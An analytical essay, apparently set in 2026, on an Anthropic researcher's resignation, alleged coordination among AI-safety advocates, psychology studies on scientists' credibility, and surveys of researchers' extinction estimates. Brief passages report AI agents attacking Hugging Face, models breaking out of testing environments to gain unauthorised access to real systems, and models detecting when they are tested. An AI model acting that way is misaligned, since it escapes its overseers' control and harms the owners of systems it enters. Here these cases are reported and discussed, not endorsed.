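Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). Critics dispute the dates, and Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) quotes a commentator who puts his time there at under two months. If so, he was further from a payout than he said, but he still left with no shares. The value of the shares he gave up is not public, but they were probably worth a lot, given investors' valuation of the company two months later.

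Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true of Anthropic, but he still owns equity in OpenAI, where he had worked since 2023. He gains if frightening talk makes AI companies more valuable, and probably loses if it leads to a slowdown. He could also expect to find other work easily, because AI researchers are scarce and have a lot of leverage over employers, according to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry.

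Speaking out brought Coxon more attention than almost any AI researcher had received before. His post had more than 170 million views within weeks, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited him in a letter inviting colleagues to a private briefing. Coxon told Time that he hoped to do work similar to the AI Futures Project's. Such a job would probably pay much less than Anthropic did, so money doesn't explain his resignation well. A desire for fame would explain it better, although he says the response surprised him.

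He revealed little. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, not on safety. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was concerned about what the pressure to race would lead to. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the label "whistleblower" because he was only saying in public what AI researchers discuss privately.

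His testimony is therefore mostly about what his colleagues believe, and that part is well supported. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Both men could be mistaken, even though they work on these systems. Coxon's remark that models now often detect when someone is testing them is more useful to an outsider, because independent researchers can check it.

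### Who helped Coxon

On 9 September the Fox News host Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out". He replied, "Not at all." Two weeks later, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) reported that DEY., a public relations firm with many safety advocates among its clients, had been booking his interviews. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) says the evidence was an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September, along with statements from two people who said they had direct knowledge of the arrangement. One source told Pirate Wires that the firm had also booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions.

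If the report is accurate, "Not at all" was untrue on any ordinary reading of the question. Coxon gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, saying that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. He admitted gathering about ten people in a group chat to spread it. An email about an interview on 9 September does not contradict the narrower denial. The advance booking of Soares is harder to reconcile with it, since it suggests that the firm knew when Coxon would speak. But Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, so the firm could have heard about the resignation without planning it.

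This is the best evidence of concealment in the case, and it gives fair reason to trust Coxon less about his own publicity, but it has little bearing on what he said about AI. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that Pirate Wires did not challenge his claims about risk. It also reports that DEY.'s clients have included Timnit Gebru, a fierce critic of the ideology behind much AI safety work. A firm that has worked for both her and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone, is unlikely to be coordinating a single movement.

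Some critics think the plan began years earlier. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) describes a "long-time AGI doomer" who joined the industry and chose his moment to speak. His evidence is that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London residential college that reportedly received effective-altruism money, and reportedly won a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He calls the exact figure "online gossip" because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. But Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI himself, grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt.

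The scholarship would make it likely that Coxon cared about the far future before he joined OpenAI, and he says he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. The infiltration theory less easily explains why he then spent about three years helping to make models more capable, and stayed in that job when a friend argued that it could be dangerous for the world. A former OpenAI colleague, Will DePue, remembered him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. An infiltrator might behave like this to avoid suspicion, but we would also expect this behavior from someone whose worries grew slowly.

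### The Stanford Review's case for a plan

On 29 October 2026, The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, accused effective altruists of using three events to win public support for a compulsory slowdown: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Coxon's resignation.

According to the Review, the letter appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack. About 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed it, asking the government to slow automated AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight and Encode, helped to organise it. The Review quotes a public acknowledgement of their "organizational support", so this help was not secret. Organisers can supply a draft, a website and a deadline, but they cannot make 1,300 people agree with the result. A reader might still want to know who wrote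 the text and who chose the date.

Most of the article is about personal and financial ties. The Review lists the past employers, donors, EA Forum accounts and even former romantic partners of people at Guidelight, METR and Redwood Research. Many of the funding ties are real, but a few donors fund so much AI safety work that almost any group of researchers in the field would have similar ties, whether or not they had a secret plan. An EA Forum account is even weaker evidence, since anyone can open one.

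Several of the Review's claims are wrong or misleading. It says Tallinn founded and leads both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, but he is one of several co-founders of the institute, and Max Tegmark is its president. It links Page Hedley of Guidelight to Sam Bankman-Fried because Hedley's former employer, Longview Philanthropy, received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund. But FTX collapsed in 2022, and by the Review's own dates Hedley was a director at Longview from 2024 to 2025. The Review introduces Steven Adler, also of Guidelight, by his previous job at an institute founded by Jason Crawford, whom it calls an effective altruist. Crawford is better known for promoting technological progress, and the article leaves out something more relevant, that Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for about four years.

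The Review also points out that Anthropic is near the top of the donor lists of two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who introduced AI bills on 23 July. American companies may not give directly to candidates for Congress, so these lists combine gifts from a company's employees and its political committee. The donations give voters a reason to look closely at the bills. But the Review calls Obernolte's bill an amended version, which suggests that work on it began before anyone knew about the attack.

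The investigation of the attack is especially hard to explain under this theory. The Review presents the 91-page report by METR and Redwood, published on 26 August, as groundwork for what followed, but OpenAI brought in the investigators itself, even though it had the most to lose from their findings. The attack was also not the "standalone" incident the Review calls it. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

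The evidence of coordination is stronger for Coxon's announcement. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted, and his account was less than a week old and had no followers. Kokotajlo and Encode's Nathan Calvin reposted the announcement within 15 minutes. Somebody clearly planned the announcement, and Coxon's group chat could explain the early reposts. None of this shows that the same people planned the July letter, the August report or Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September.

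The order of events in 2026 doesn't show that a hidden group directed them either. After a bank fails or an aircraft crashes, people who had worried for years write letters, legislators introduce bills and investigators publish reports, usually without anyone directing them all. Many of them know one another and try to use the opportunity. To show hidden direction, the Review would need evidence such as a message assigning people their parts before the attack became public, or a participant's account of such an arrangement, and it offers neither.

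There is evidence of hidden campaigning elsewhere in the AI debate. Calvin received press questions from a "Michael Chen" at a news site called Acutus, but could find no record of a reporter by that name there. Tom's Hardware reported that the site's source code contained tools for automated interviews, and that its few shares on X came largely from the head of a public relations firm. One of that firm's clients is a consultancy whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC. Leading the Future said that an outside vendor had used Acutus without the super PAC's knowledge.

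Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* describes Irreplaceable, which launched on 28 August and offered organisers $2,000 a week to coordinate student walkouts against AI. The group's website names no donors, and one of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety. An outsider cannot tell who pays for the campaign, which is a better reason to be suspicious of safety advocates than anything the Review found about the July letter.

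### Pressure on staff to keep quiet

In autumn 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, released interviews with current and former employees of AI companies about whether AI might end humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz, a safety advocate, writes in thezvi that such interviews tend to come from former employees because companies discourage current ones from talking, mainly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. He thinks this counts against the idea that the companies use talk of catastrophe as marketing, since no company would censor its staff on a subject it was trying to promote.

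This is a good argument against the cruder forms of the marketing theory, and OpenAI's old exit agreements support it. But a company could want its chief executive to warn about AI in general terms and still not want engineers to describe particular failures. Non-disparagement clauses are also used in many industries and cover complaints about pay as well as fears of extinction. The silence isn't complete, either. Hubinger agreed with Coxon in public while working at Anthropic, and 1,300 employees signed the July letter.

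The Palisade interviews can show that some people with inside experience are afraid, but not how many. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are very worried. If a quarter of the worried employees and a tenth of the others leave, the company loses 50 worried people and 80 others. If half of the worried leavers and a tenth of the other leavers agree to an interview, 25 of the 33 interviewees will be very worried, or about three-quarters, compared with a fifth of the original staff. Robert O'Callahan, who designed AI chips at Google, resigned that autumn because he thought AI was progressing too fast. A colleague who disagreed with him had no such reason to resign, and no reason to tell an interviewer why they stayed. Pressure on current staff could bias the interviews the other way, by keeping worried people who stayed from speaking. An anonymous survey of everyone at a company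 would be much better evidence of how many are afraid.

The pressure became a public dispute when OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn. According to CNBC (2026), OpenAI said they had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to working with them.

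Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee who tells an evaluator more than the company has approved may be breaking a rule on confidential information. To judge between them, an outsider would need to know what the two men shared, what the rules were at the time, and whether OpenAI had dismissed people for similar breaches that had nothing to do with safety. Whatever the reason, employees who believe Balesni's account will be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

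## Experiments on how audiences judge scientists who are attacked, paid or campaigning

Most people who hear that a billionaire funds a researcher, or that a publicist helped with a resignation, will never check the records. They hear the warning and the accusation together and decide how much of each to believe. Psychologists have studied these decisions, mostly with invented scientists who talk about medicine, energy or the climate. None of the experiments below tested an accusation against an AI researcher, so applying them to the dispute about AI takes some guesswork.

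### Attacking the scientist or the study

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) compared six ways of undermining a scientific claim. They first had 439 American college students each read 24 short items. Twelve were included only to disguise the purpose of the study, and the other 12 each credited a finding to a named researcher. In one, a Dr Martinez said that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The team invented the findings or chose obscure ones, so that few participants would already have an opinion.

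Six of the 12 claims appeared alone, and each of the others came with a sentence attacking the researcher, the study or both. Participants rated their attitude to the truth of each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). Barnes and colleagues compared the ratings of claims that came with an attack with the average for the same claim without one. They then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from an internet panel. The table shows how many points each attack moved people towards opposition, with the shift in standard deviations in brackets.

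| Sentence added to the claim | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| The researcher fabricated data in this study | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| The researcher fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| The researcher had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| The researcher's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
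| Other researchers consider the researcher sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

Learning that Dr Martinez had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker did about as much damage as learning that his study had no control group. The differences among the first four rows were too small to be statistically reliable. Doubts about competence made no reliable difference. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may care more about a researcher's honesty and intentions than about ability, though the charge of sloppiness was also only hearsay, which may have weakened it. If the same holds for AI, a critic could persuade the public almost as well by attacking a speaker's funding as by challenging the evidence.

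The participants may have reacted reasonably, since they had only Dr Martinez's word for his finding and his interests were therefore relevant. The experiment can't show whether they went too far, because nobody asked them what they thought of the powder before they heard from him. Suppose they would have rated the claim 3.8 with no researcher behind it, and 3.0 on his word. Learning about the consultancy should then take them back to about 3.8. Anyone who went on to 4.5 would be treating his fee as evidence that the powder doesn't work. People who call the danger of AI a hoax because Anthropic profits from it make the same mistake.

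Participants also had no reason to doubt the accusations, and Dr Martinez never had a chance to answer them. In the AI dispute, the accused usually reply, and the accusers face accusations of their own. Barnes and colleagues measured attitudes immediately after each attack, so we don't know whether the effect would last after a reply, or even until the next day.

### Scientists who campaign

Scientists often worry that campaigning will make the public trust them less. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). Their 1,235 participants read about an invented Dr Dave Wilson, who was either a climate scientist or the chief meteorologist at a local television station, according to IFLScience. They also saw a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given.

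The post had six versions, which Eos describes as six levels of advocacy. In one, Dr Wilson only reported that atmospheric carbon dioxide had reached 400 parts per million. In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action without saying what kind, asked for lower emissions from coal-fired power plants, or argued for more nuclear plants. One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation that most of this advocacy did not noticeably lower Dr Wilson's credibility or that of scientists in general; his own fell only when he argued for more nuclear plants.

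"Not noticeably" does not rule out a small loss. If the researchers divided participants evenly, about 206 people saw each post. Comparing two groups of that size would miss a real difference of a fifth of a standard deviation about half the time, but it would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one Barnes and colleagues found for a conflict of interest. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary campaigning does less damage than an undisclosed fee, but not that it does no damage.

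The nuclear result may matter more for AI. Most people can agree with a call for "action", but some will dislike a particular measure. Asking AI companies to be careful probably risks little credibility, while asking them to stop training new models may risk more. But only one post mentioned nuclear power, so we can't tell whether its unpopularity or something else about it reduced credibility. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned that they were no "green light" to speak without thinking about the consequences, according to the publisher's release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

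Participants rated all of Dr Wilson's posts as more scientific than political, and none of the posts was openly partisan. Conservatives found him less credible whether or not he campaigned. Later online experiments tested partisanship directly by having 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists rate invented academics with varied political affiliations. They rated the politically neutral academics as the most credible, and the stronger an academic's left-wing or right-wing posts were, the less they believed the academic's research. People with the opposite politics were especially unwilling to read it.

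This suggests that the most damaging accusation in the September 2026 campaign may have been the one least related to AI. If listeners see a warning about AI as a Democratic message, many Republicans may discount it even when the speaker belongs to no party and asks for nothing. Advocates who endorse candidates probably make this worse.

### Scientists who don't follow their own advice

The heads of AI companies warn about systems they are racing to build. The closest case psychologists have tested is a climate scientist who tells others to save energy but wastes it at home. Attari, Krantz and Weber repeated and extended an experiment they published in 2016 in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019). They recruited 3,646 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

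Each participant read about a talk by a leading climate researcher. He advised his audience to fly less, use less energy at home and take public transport, and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. Someone in the audience then asked about the researcher's own energy use. In one version he had a modest home with a low energy bill. In the other he had a large home with a high bill, and had not invested in efficient appliances.

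Participants rated his credibility on six items, which the team combined into a scale from −1 to +1. He averaged +0.51 with the modest home and +0.07 with the large one. In 2016 the averages had been +0.55 and 0.00, so the effect held up in a much larger sample. In the earlier experiment, the effect appeared whether or not participants thought climate change was important.

Support for his policy fell much less. On a five-point scale, the large home lowered support by about 0.2 points for five of the six policies. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the drop was 0.07 points, which could easily have been chance.

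Part of the larger drop in credibility comes from how Attari and colleagues measured it. One of the six items asked whether the researcher's behaviour matched his advice, and another asked whether he had good reasons for his behaviour. Participants who had just read about his energy bill could rate him lower on both without doubting anything he had said about the climate. The smaller effect on policy support better indicates how much hypocrisy damages a speaker's cause.

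Attari and colleagues also found that policy support rose with credibility. Of the 81 people who found the advocate of a carbon tax most credible, 69 supported the tax, compared with four of the 34 who found him least credible. But people who already want a carbon tax may think better of a scientist who recommends one, so his credibility may not have caused their support.

Sparkman (2020) describes research on people who encouraged other residents to install solar panels. Those who had no panels themselves seemed less credible and were less successful at recruiting others. The residents being recruited had to make an actual purchase, so the finding is harder to dismiss than answers to an online questionnaire.

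Scientists could recover their credibility by changing their behavior. In a second experiment with 1,772 people, Attari and colleagues described a researcher who had once flown all over the world or run a wasteful home, and had since cut back partly or completely. Either degree of reform brought his credibility close to that of a researcher with a small footprint. By analogy, people who leave an AI company before they warn about it should seem more credible than those who stay. This might help explain why Coxon's resignation drew so much attention even though he had revealed very little.

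The comparison with AI executives has limits. Attari and colleagues concentrated on home energy partly because many people may excuse a researcher's flights as part of the job, and the researcher they described gave no reason for his large energy bill. AI executives usually do give a reason for building AI, for instance that a less careful company would otherwise build the same systems first. The experiment didn't measure how many listeners would accept such a reason and how many would call it an excuse.

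An AI company's conduct is also better evidence about its warnings than a climate scientist's home energy use is about climate change, because outsiders can check the scientist's data but often have to take an executive's word about an unreleased model.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Listeners can allow for a speaker's interest only if they know about it, so the usual remedy is disclosure. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies against conflicts of interest rely on it. Experiments have found that disclosure can lead people to discount a speaker's claims too much or too little.

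Some of the evidence that people discount industry-funded research too much comes from doctors. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave American physicians summaries of trials of invented drugs, varying how rigorous the trials were and whether the drug industry had paid for them. The physicians trusted industry-funded trials less and were less willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them, even when the trials were rigorous.

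Doctors had some reason to be suspicious of industry-funded trials. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a later trial with general practitioners, cites several studies in which industry-funded trials reached positive conclusions more often than others did, and internal documents showing that companies had reported favourable results selectively. A doctor who reads one excellent trial can't tell how many disappointing ones the company left unpublished. But a rigorous design rules out many other causes of false results, so a doctor who discounts every industry-funded trial equally will probably trust the most rigorous ones too little.

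Doctors don't always react this strongly. In the later trial, the general practitioners saw abstracts with or without information about funding and conflicts of interest. The researchers found no evidence that this information had a large effect on the doctors' confidence in the conclusions, though a smaller effect is possible. The two results make it hard to predict how much a stated interest will lower an audience's confidence, even when the audience has medical training.

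Disclosing a conflict of interest can also affect the speaker. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Advisers paid for high guesses exaggerated more when this incentive was disclosed than when it was not, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

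Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest, and examined both in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). One is strategic, since advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice will inflate it to compensate. The other is moral licensing, where advisers feel that disclosure gave listeners fair warning and entitles them to push harder.

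A house sale shows why listeners find it hard to correct for a speaker's bias by the right amount. Suppose a fair valuation is $400,000, and an adviser secretly paid by the seller says $420,000. A buyer who believes this overestimates the value by $20,000. If the adviser instead discloses the payment and says $450,000, a cautious buyer might deduct $15,000 and settle on $435,000, which is further from the fair value. If another adviser discloses the same payment but gives the honest figure of $400,000, the same deduction would leave the buyer $15,000 too low. In both cases of disclosure, the buyer knows that the adviser has a reason to exaggerate, but not how much the adviser has exaggerated, if at all.

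Researchers disagree about how often disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020) review the evidence in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and observe that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm in some experiments. But they think the encouraging results often come from experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the speaker is lying on purpose. Biased doctors mostly believe what they tell their patients, and the same is probably true of most people who argue about AI. A listener who looks for signs of lying will find none and may conclude that the conflict of interest did no harm.

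Cain and colleagues found that people discount biased advice better when they see it next to unbiased advice. A news report about AI could apply this by following an executive's warning with the view of someone who has no stake in the company, as well as mentioning the executive's shares. Such a person isn't easy to find, because so many researchers in the field have taken money from technology companies or safety donors.

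Disclosure is still useful, because a buyer who never learns of the seller's payment has no reason to get a second valuation. But an AI executive who opens a speech with "of course, I have a financial interest" has not made the rest of it more reliable, and a donor's name at the foot of an article doesn't tell readers how much to discount its claims.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

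A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* charged that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. It told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes the editorial and replies that people can care about both kinds of risk and about the connections between them. Its author had been academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he had a stake in the matter.

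The disagreement is partly about psychology. A frightening story about extinction could reduce people's worry about bias or unemployment if they have a limited capacity for worry. But if worry about one danger makes people more alert to others, the warnings could even help campaigners against present harms.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether messages about existential risk distract people from AI's current harms. They exposed people to such messages and then asked how concerned they were about various dangers of AI. The messages increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about current harms. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that this result weighs against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis at the level of individuals.

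This is much more direct evidence on the hypothesis than the comparisons of funding and legislation that Swoboda and colleagues used to question it. It also suggests that warnings work on the public, at least in the short run. But people in a survey rate their worry about each danger separately, so they can say they are "very worried" about all of them, whereas they have to choose when deciding how to spend an evening or where to donate.

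Governments, newspapers and foundations have limited time, space and money, so they constantly have to choose which problems to address. The review on anthropomorphism leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulatory attention from other problems. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. Researchers could test for such a shift by counting hearings, grants and front pages on present harms before and after the warnings of 2023, but they would still have to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT.

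Even if the warnings were found to have crowded out other subjects, this would not show why people gave them. Advocates who sincerely fear extinction would want legislators to spend time on it, which would crowd out other subjects just as a planned distraction would.

### Two experts who disagree

Audiences often hear about the AI dispute from two experts, one who is afraid and one who isn't. This is false balance if nearly all experts agree with one of them. False balance means giving two sides equal time when opinion or evidence is not evenly divided. Northwestern University (2022) reported that its own staff's studies of news coverage suggest false balance can lead people to doubt the scientific consensus on climate change.

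Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, asked whether hearing from one expert on each side would still mislead people who knew exactly how many experts held each view. He used real answers from a panel of economists at leading American universities. On the panel, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than rules such as fuel economy standards, and 2% disagreed. Only 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed. He also used one other statement with strong agreement and one without.

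Each of the 393 participants whose answers he analysed saw one statement with the percentages. Some also saw a short comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed, clearly labelled as examples. Everyone then judged how much the panel agreed. Participants who saw the comments perceived less agreement on the statements that most economists supported, but the comments made little difference on the divisive ones. Those who saw the comments were also less likely to think there was enough agreement on the widely supported statements to guide government policy.

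The effects were modest. The combination of whether a participant saw the comments and whether the panel agreed accounted for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. Even a small effect is interesting, because the comments added no information about the split beyond what was already in the percentages.

Koehler's earlier experiments with film reviews suggest what may be happening. Participants saw how many critics had liked each film and estimated its overall score, with or without quotations from the best and worst reviews. In the last experiment, the quotations lowered the average estimate for well-reviewed films from 88.9 to 84.0 out of 100, so participants could still interpret the counts fairly well. But when Koehler asked afterwards how much the critics had agreed in general, people who had seen the opposing quotations rated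 agreement about one standard deviation lower.

He could not determine why. People may not take into account that someone picked the dissenter because she dissented. They may also move towards a middle position when they see two sides, or become less confident when they see any conflict. If the first explanation is right, a programme about AI would do more good by explaining how it chose its guests than by reading out a percentage.

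The divisive statements, on which the pair did little harm, are probably the better model for the AI dispute, because leading researchers disagree sharply about it. But AI risk covers many questions, and experts may agree on some and not others. A debate between someone who expects extinction and someone who calls it absurd could leave viewers thinking that experts also disagree about whether companies should report dangerous test results, even if nearly all experts agree on that.

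### Why these results may not transfer to AI

Koehler could tell that participants were wrong if they thought economists were divided about carbon taxes, because Koehler had a count of the economists' opinions. Climate researchers have a similar standard, since roughly 97% of experts accept that humans are warming the planet. There is no such agreement about AI catastrophe, so an experimenter could show that the words "funded by effective altruists" make people less afraid of AI, but not whether this brings them closer to the truth.

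In medicine, researchers can estimate how much to discount a conclusion for a conflict of interest by comparing the conclusions of industry-funded trials with those of independent ones. Nobody can do this for warnings of extinction, because we can't tell in 2026 whether a warning about the 2030s is correct, and nobody would survive to observe extinction. But researchers can check claims about what a model did in a test by repeating the test, so over time we could learn whether people paid by AI companies or by safety donors report such results less accurately.

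Dr Martinez's consultancy also gave him an obvious reason to praise the foot powder. The interest of someone who works for an AI company is less obvious. Some listeners will think she exaggerates the danger to advertise her employer's product, and others that she plays it down to avoid regulation. If disclosing her job makes the first group less worried and the second more worried, the average level of worry could stay the same even though almost everyone has changed their mind. Researchers who reported only averages would then wrongly conclude that the disclosure had no effect.

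Political hostility also makes a difference. Barnes and colleagues chose subjects on which people had no opinions, and Koehler avoided ones on which they had strong feelings. But nearly all Americans probably had preconceptions about Anthropic or effective altruism after the autumn of 2026. An accusation may have less effect in that case, because people who dislike a speaker may already have stopped listening and admirers may not believe it.

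A better experiment would use an invented AI researcher who reports a dangerous test result and calls for a law. It would vary who employs her, who funds her work and whether an independent evaluator has confirmed the result. Participants would estimate the probability that the danger is real before they hear from her, after her warning, and again after someone accuses her of a hidden agenda. If the last estimate were well below the first, participants would be treating the accusation as evidence against the danger as well as discounting her word. If their estimates fell just as far when an evaluator had confirmed the result, they would be ignoring the best reason to believe her despite her motive.

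## What surveys and forecasting records say about advocates and sceptics

People who call the fear of AI a cult belief imply that few researchers outside the cult share it. Surveys of researchers can test that, but they can't show who is right about the future, so it also helps to check whose predictions about AI have come true so far.

### Two views of AI among 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigates what separates worried experts from unworried ones. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of the Cambridge AI safety programme that paid for the study. Two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked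 in industry and 9% in AI safety.

Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. These tendencies are loose. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief explains only about 6% of the variation in the other.

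Field's best-known result is that 78% of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the detailed results). The safety researchers in the sample don't explain this result, because even if all of them agreed, so did about three-quarters of the other participants. But 43% of participants also agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Since the two shares add up to 120%, about a fifth or more must have agreed with both statements. The statements are consistent, because someone can want researchers to take the risks seriously and still think that the risks are generally exaggerated. The 78% shows that concern is respectable among these experts, but it doesn't show that most of them expect a catastrophe.

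Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Of the experts surveyed, 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. In the abstract, Field mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all. Those who knew the concept were less likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals (29%, against 41% of the others). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

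That may be true of some sceptics, and it is fair to ask a sceptic who doesn't know the idea whether they have considered the argument. But we can't assume they would accept it. Familiarity with the concept accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, because people who find a field unconvincing stop reading about it. People who can explain astrological houses are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence for astrology. Some participants also seem to have had the idea without knowing its name, since 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation.

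If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, reading the arguments should change minds. Field gave each participant one of four short passages at random, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and found no clear effect on their opinions. This is weak evidence against the ignorance explanation, because the passages took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people continued past them, or about 22 for each passage. The safety researchers, in turn, knew less than their colleagues about some standard machine learning topics, such as Markov random fields.

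### Four surveys of researchers who publish on AI

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run much larger surveys since 2016. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median probability of extinction or something as bad | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of beating humans at every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
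| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 figure, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), is for "extremely bad" long-run effects, with human extinction as an example, while the later figures are for extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who fears that people will survive but lose control of their future can therefore give a high number without expecting anyone to die. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, some respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction.

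Small changes in a question's wording can double the median answer. AI Impacts randomly gave each person one of three versions of the later question. The general version set no deadline, another asked about the next 100 years, and the third asked only about catastrophes caused by human inability to control AI. In 2023 the median was 10% for the third version and 5% for the general one, although every catastrophe the third covers should also count under the general version.

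AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face can't explain the rise in the median from 5% to 10%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Across the three versions of the question, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, because the project's 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

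Nine in ten people did not reply, and worried researchers may have been keener to answer. A reader raised this objection in a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), when the response rate was still 15%. Self-selected groups can give very different answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who attended a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of about 50% to an adapted version of the general question.

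AI Impacts has a good reply. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, which means that few people quit when they saw the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else, so activists can't have produced that number. But this reply has a drawback, because it means that people who had hardly considered the subject gave many of the answers.

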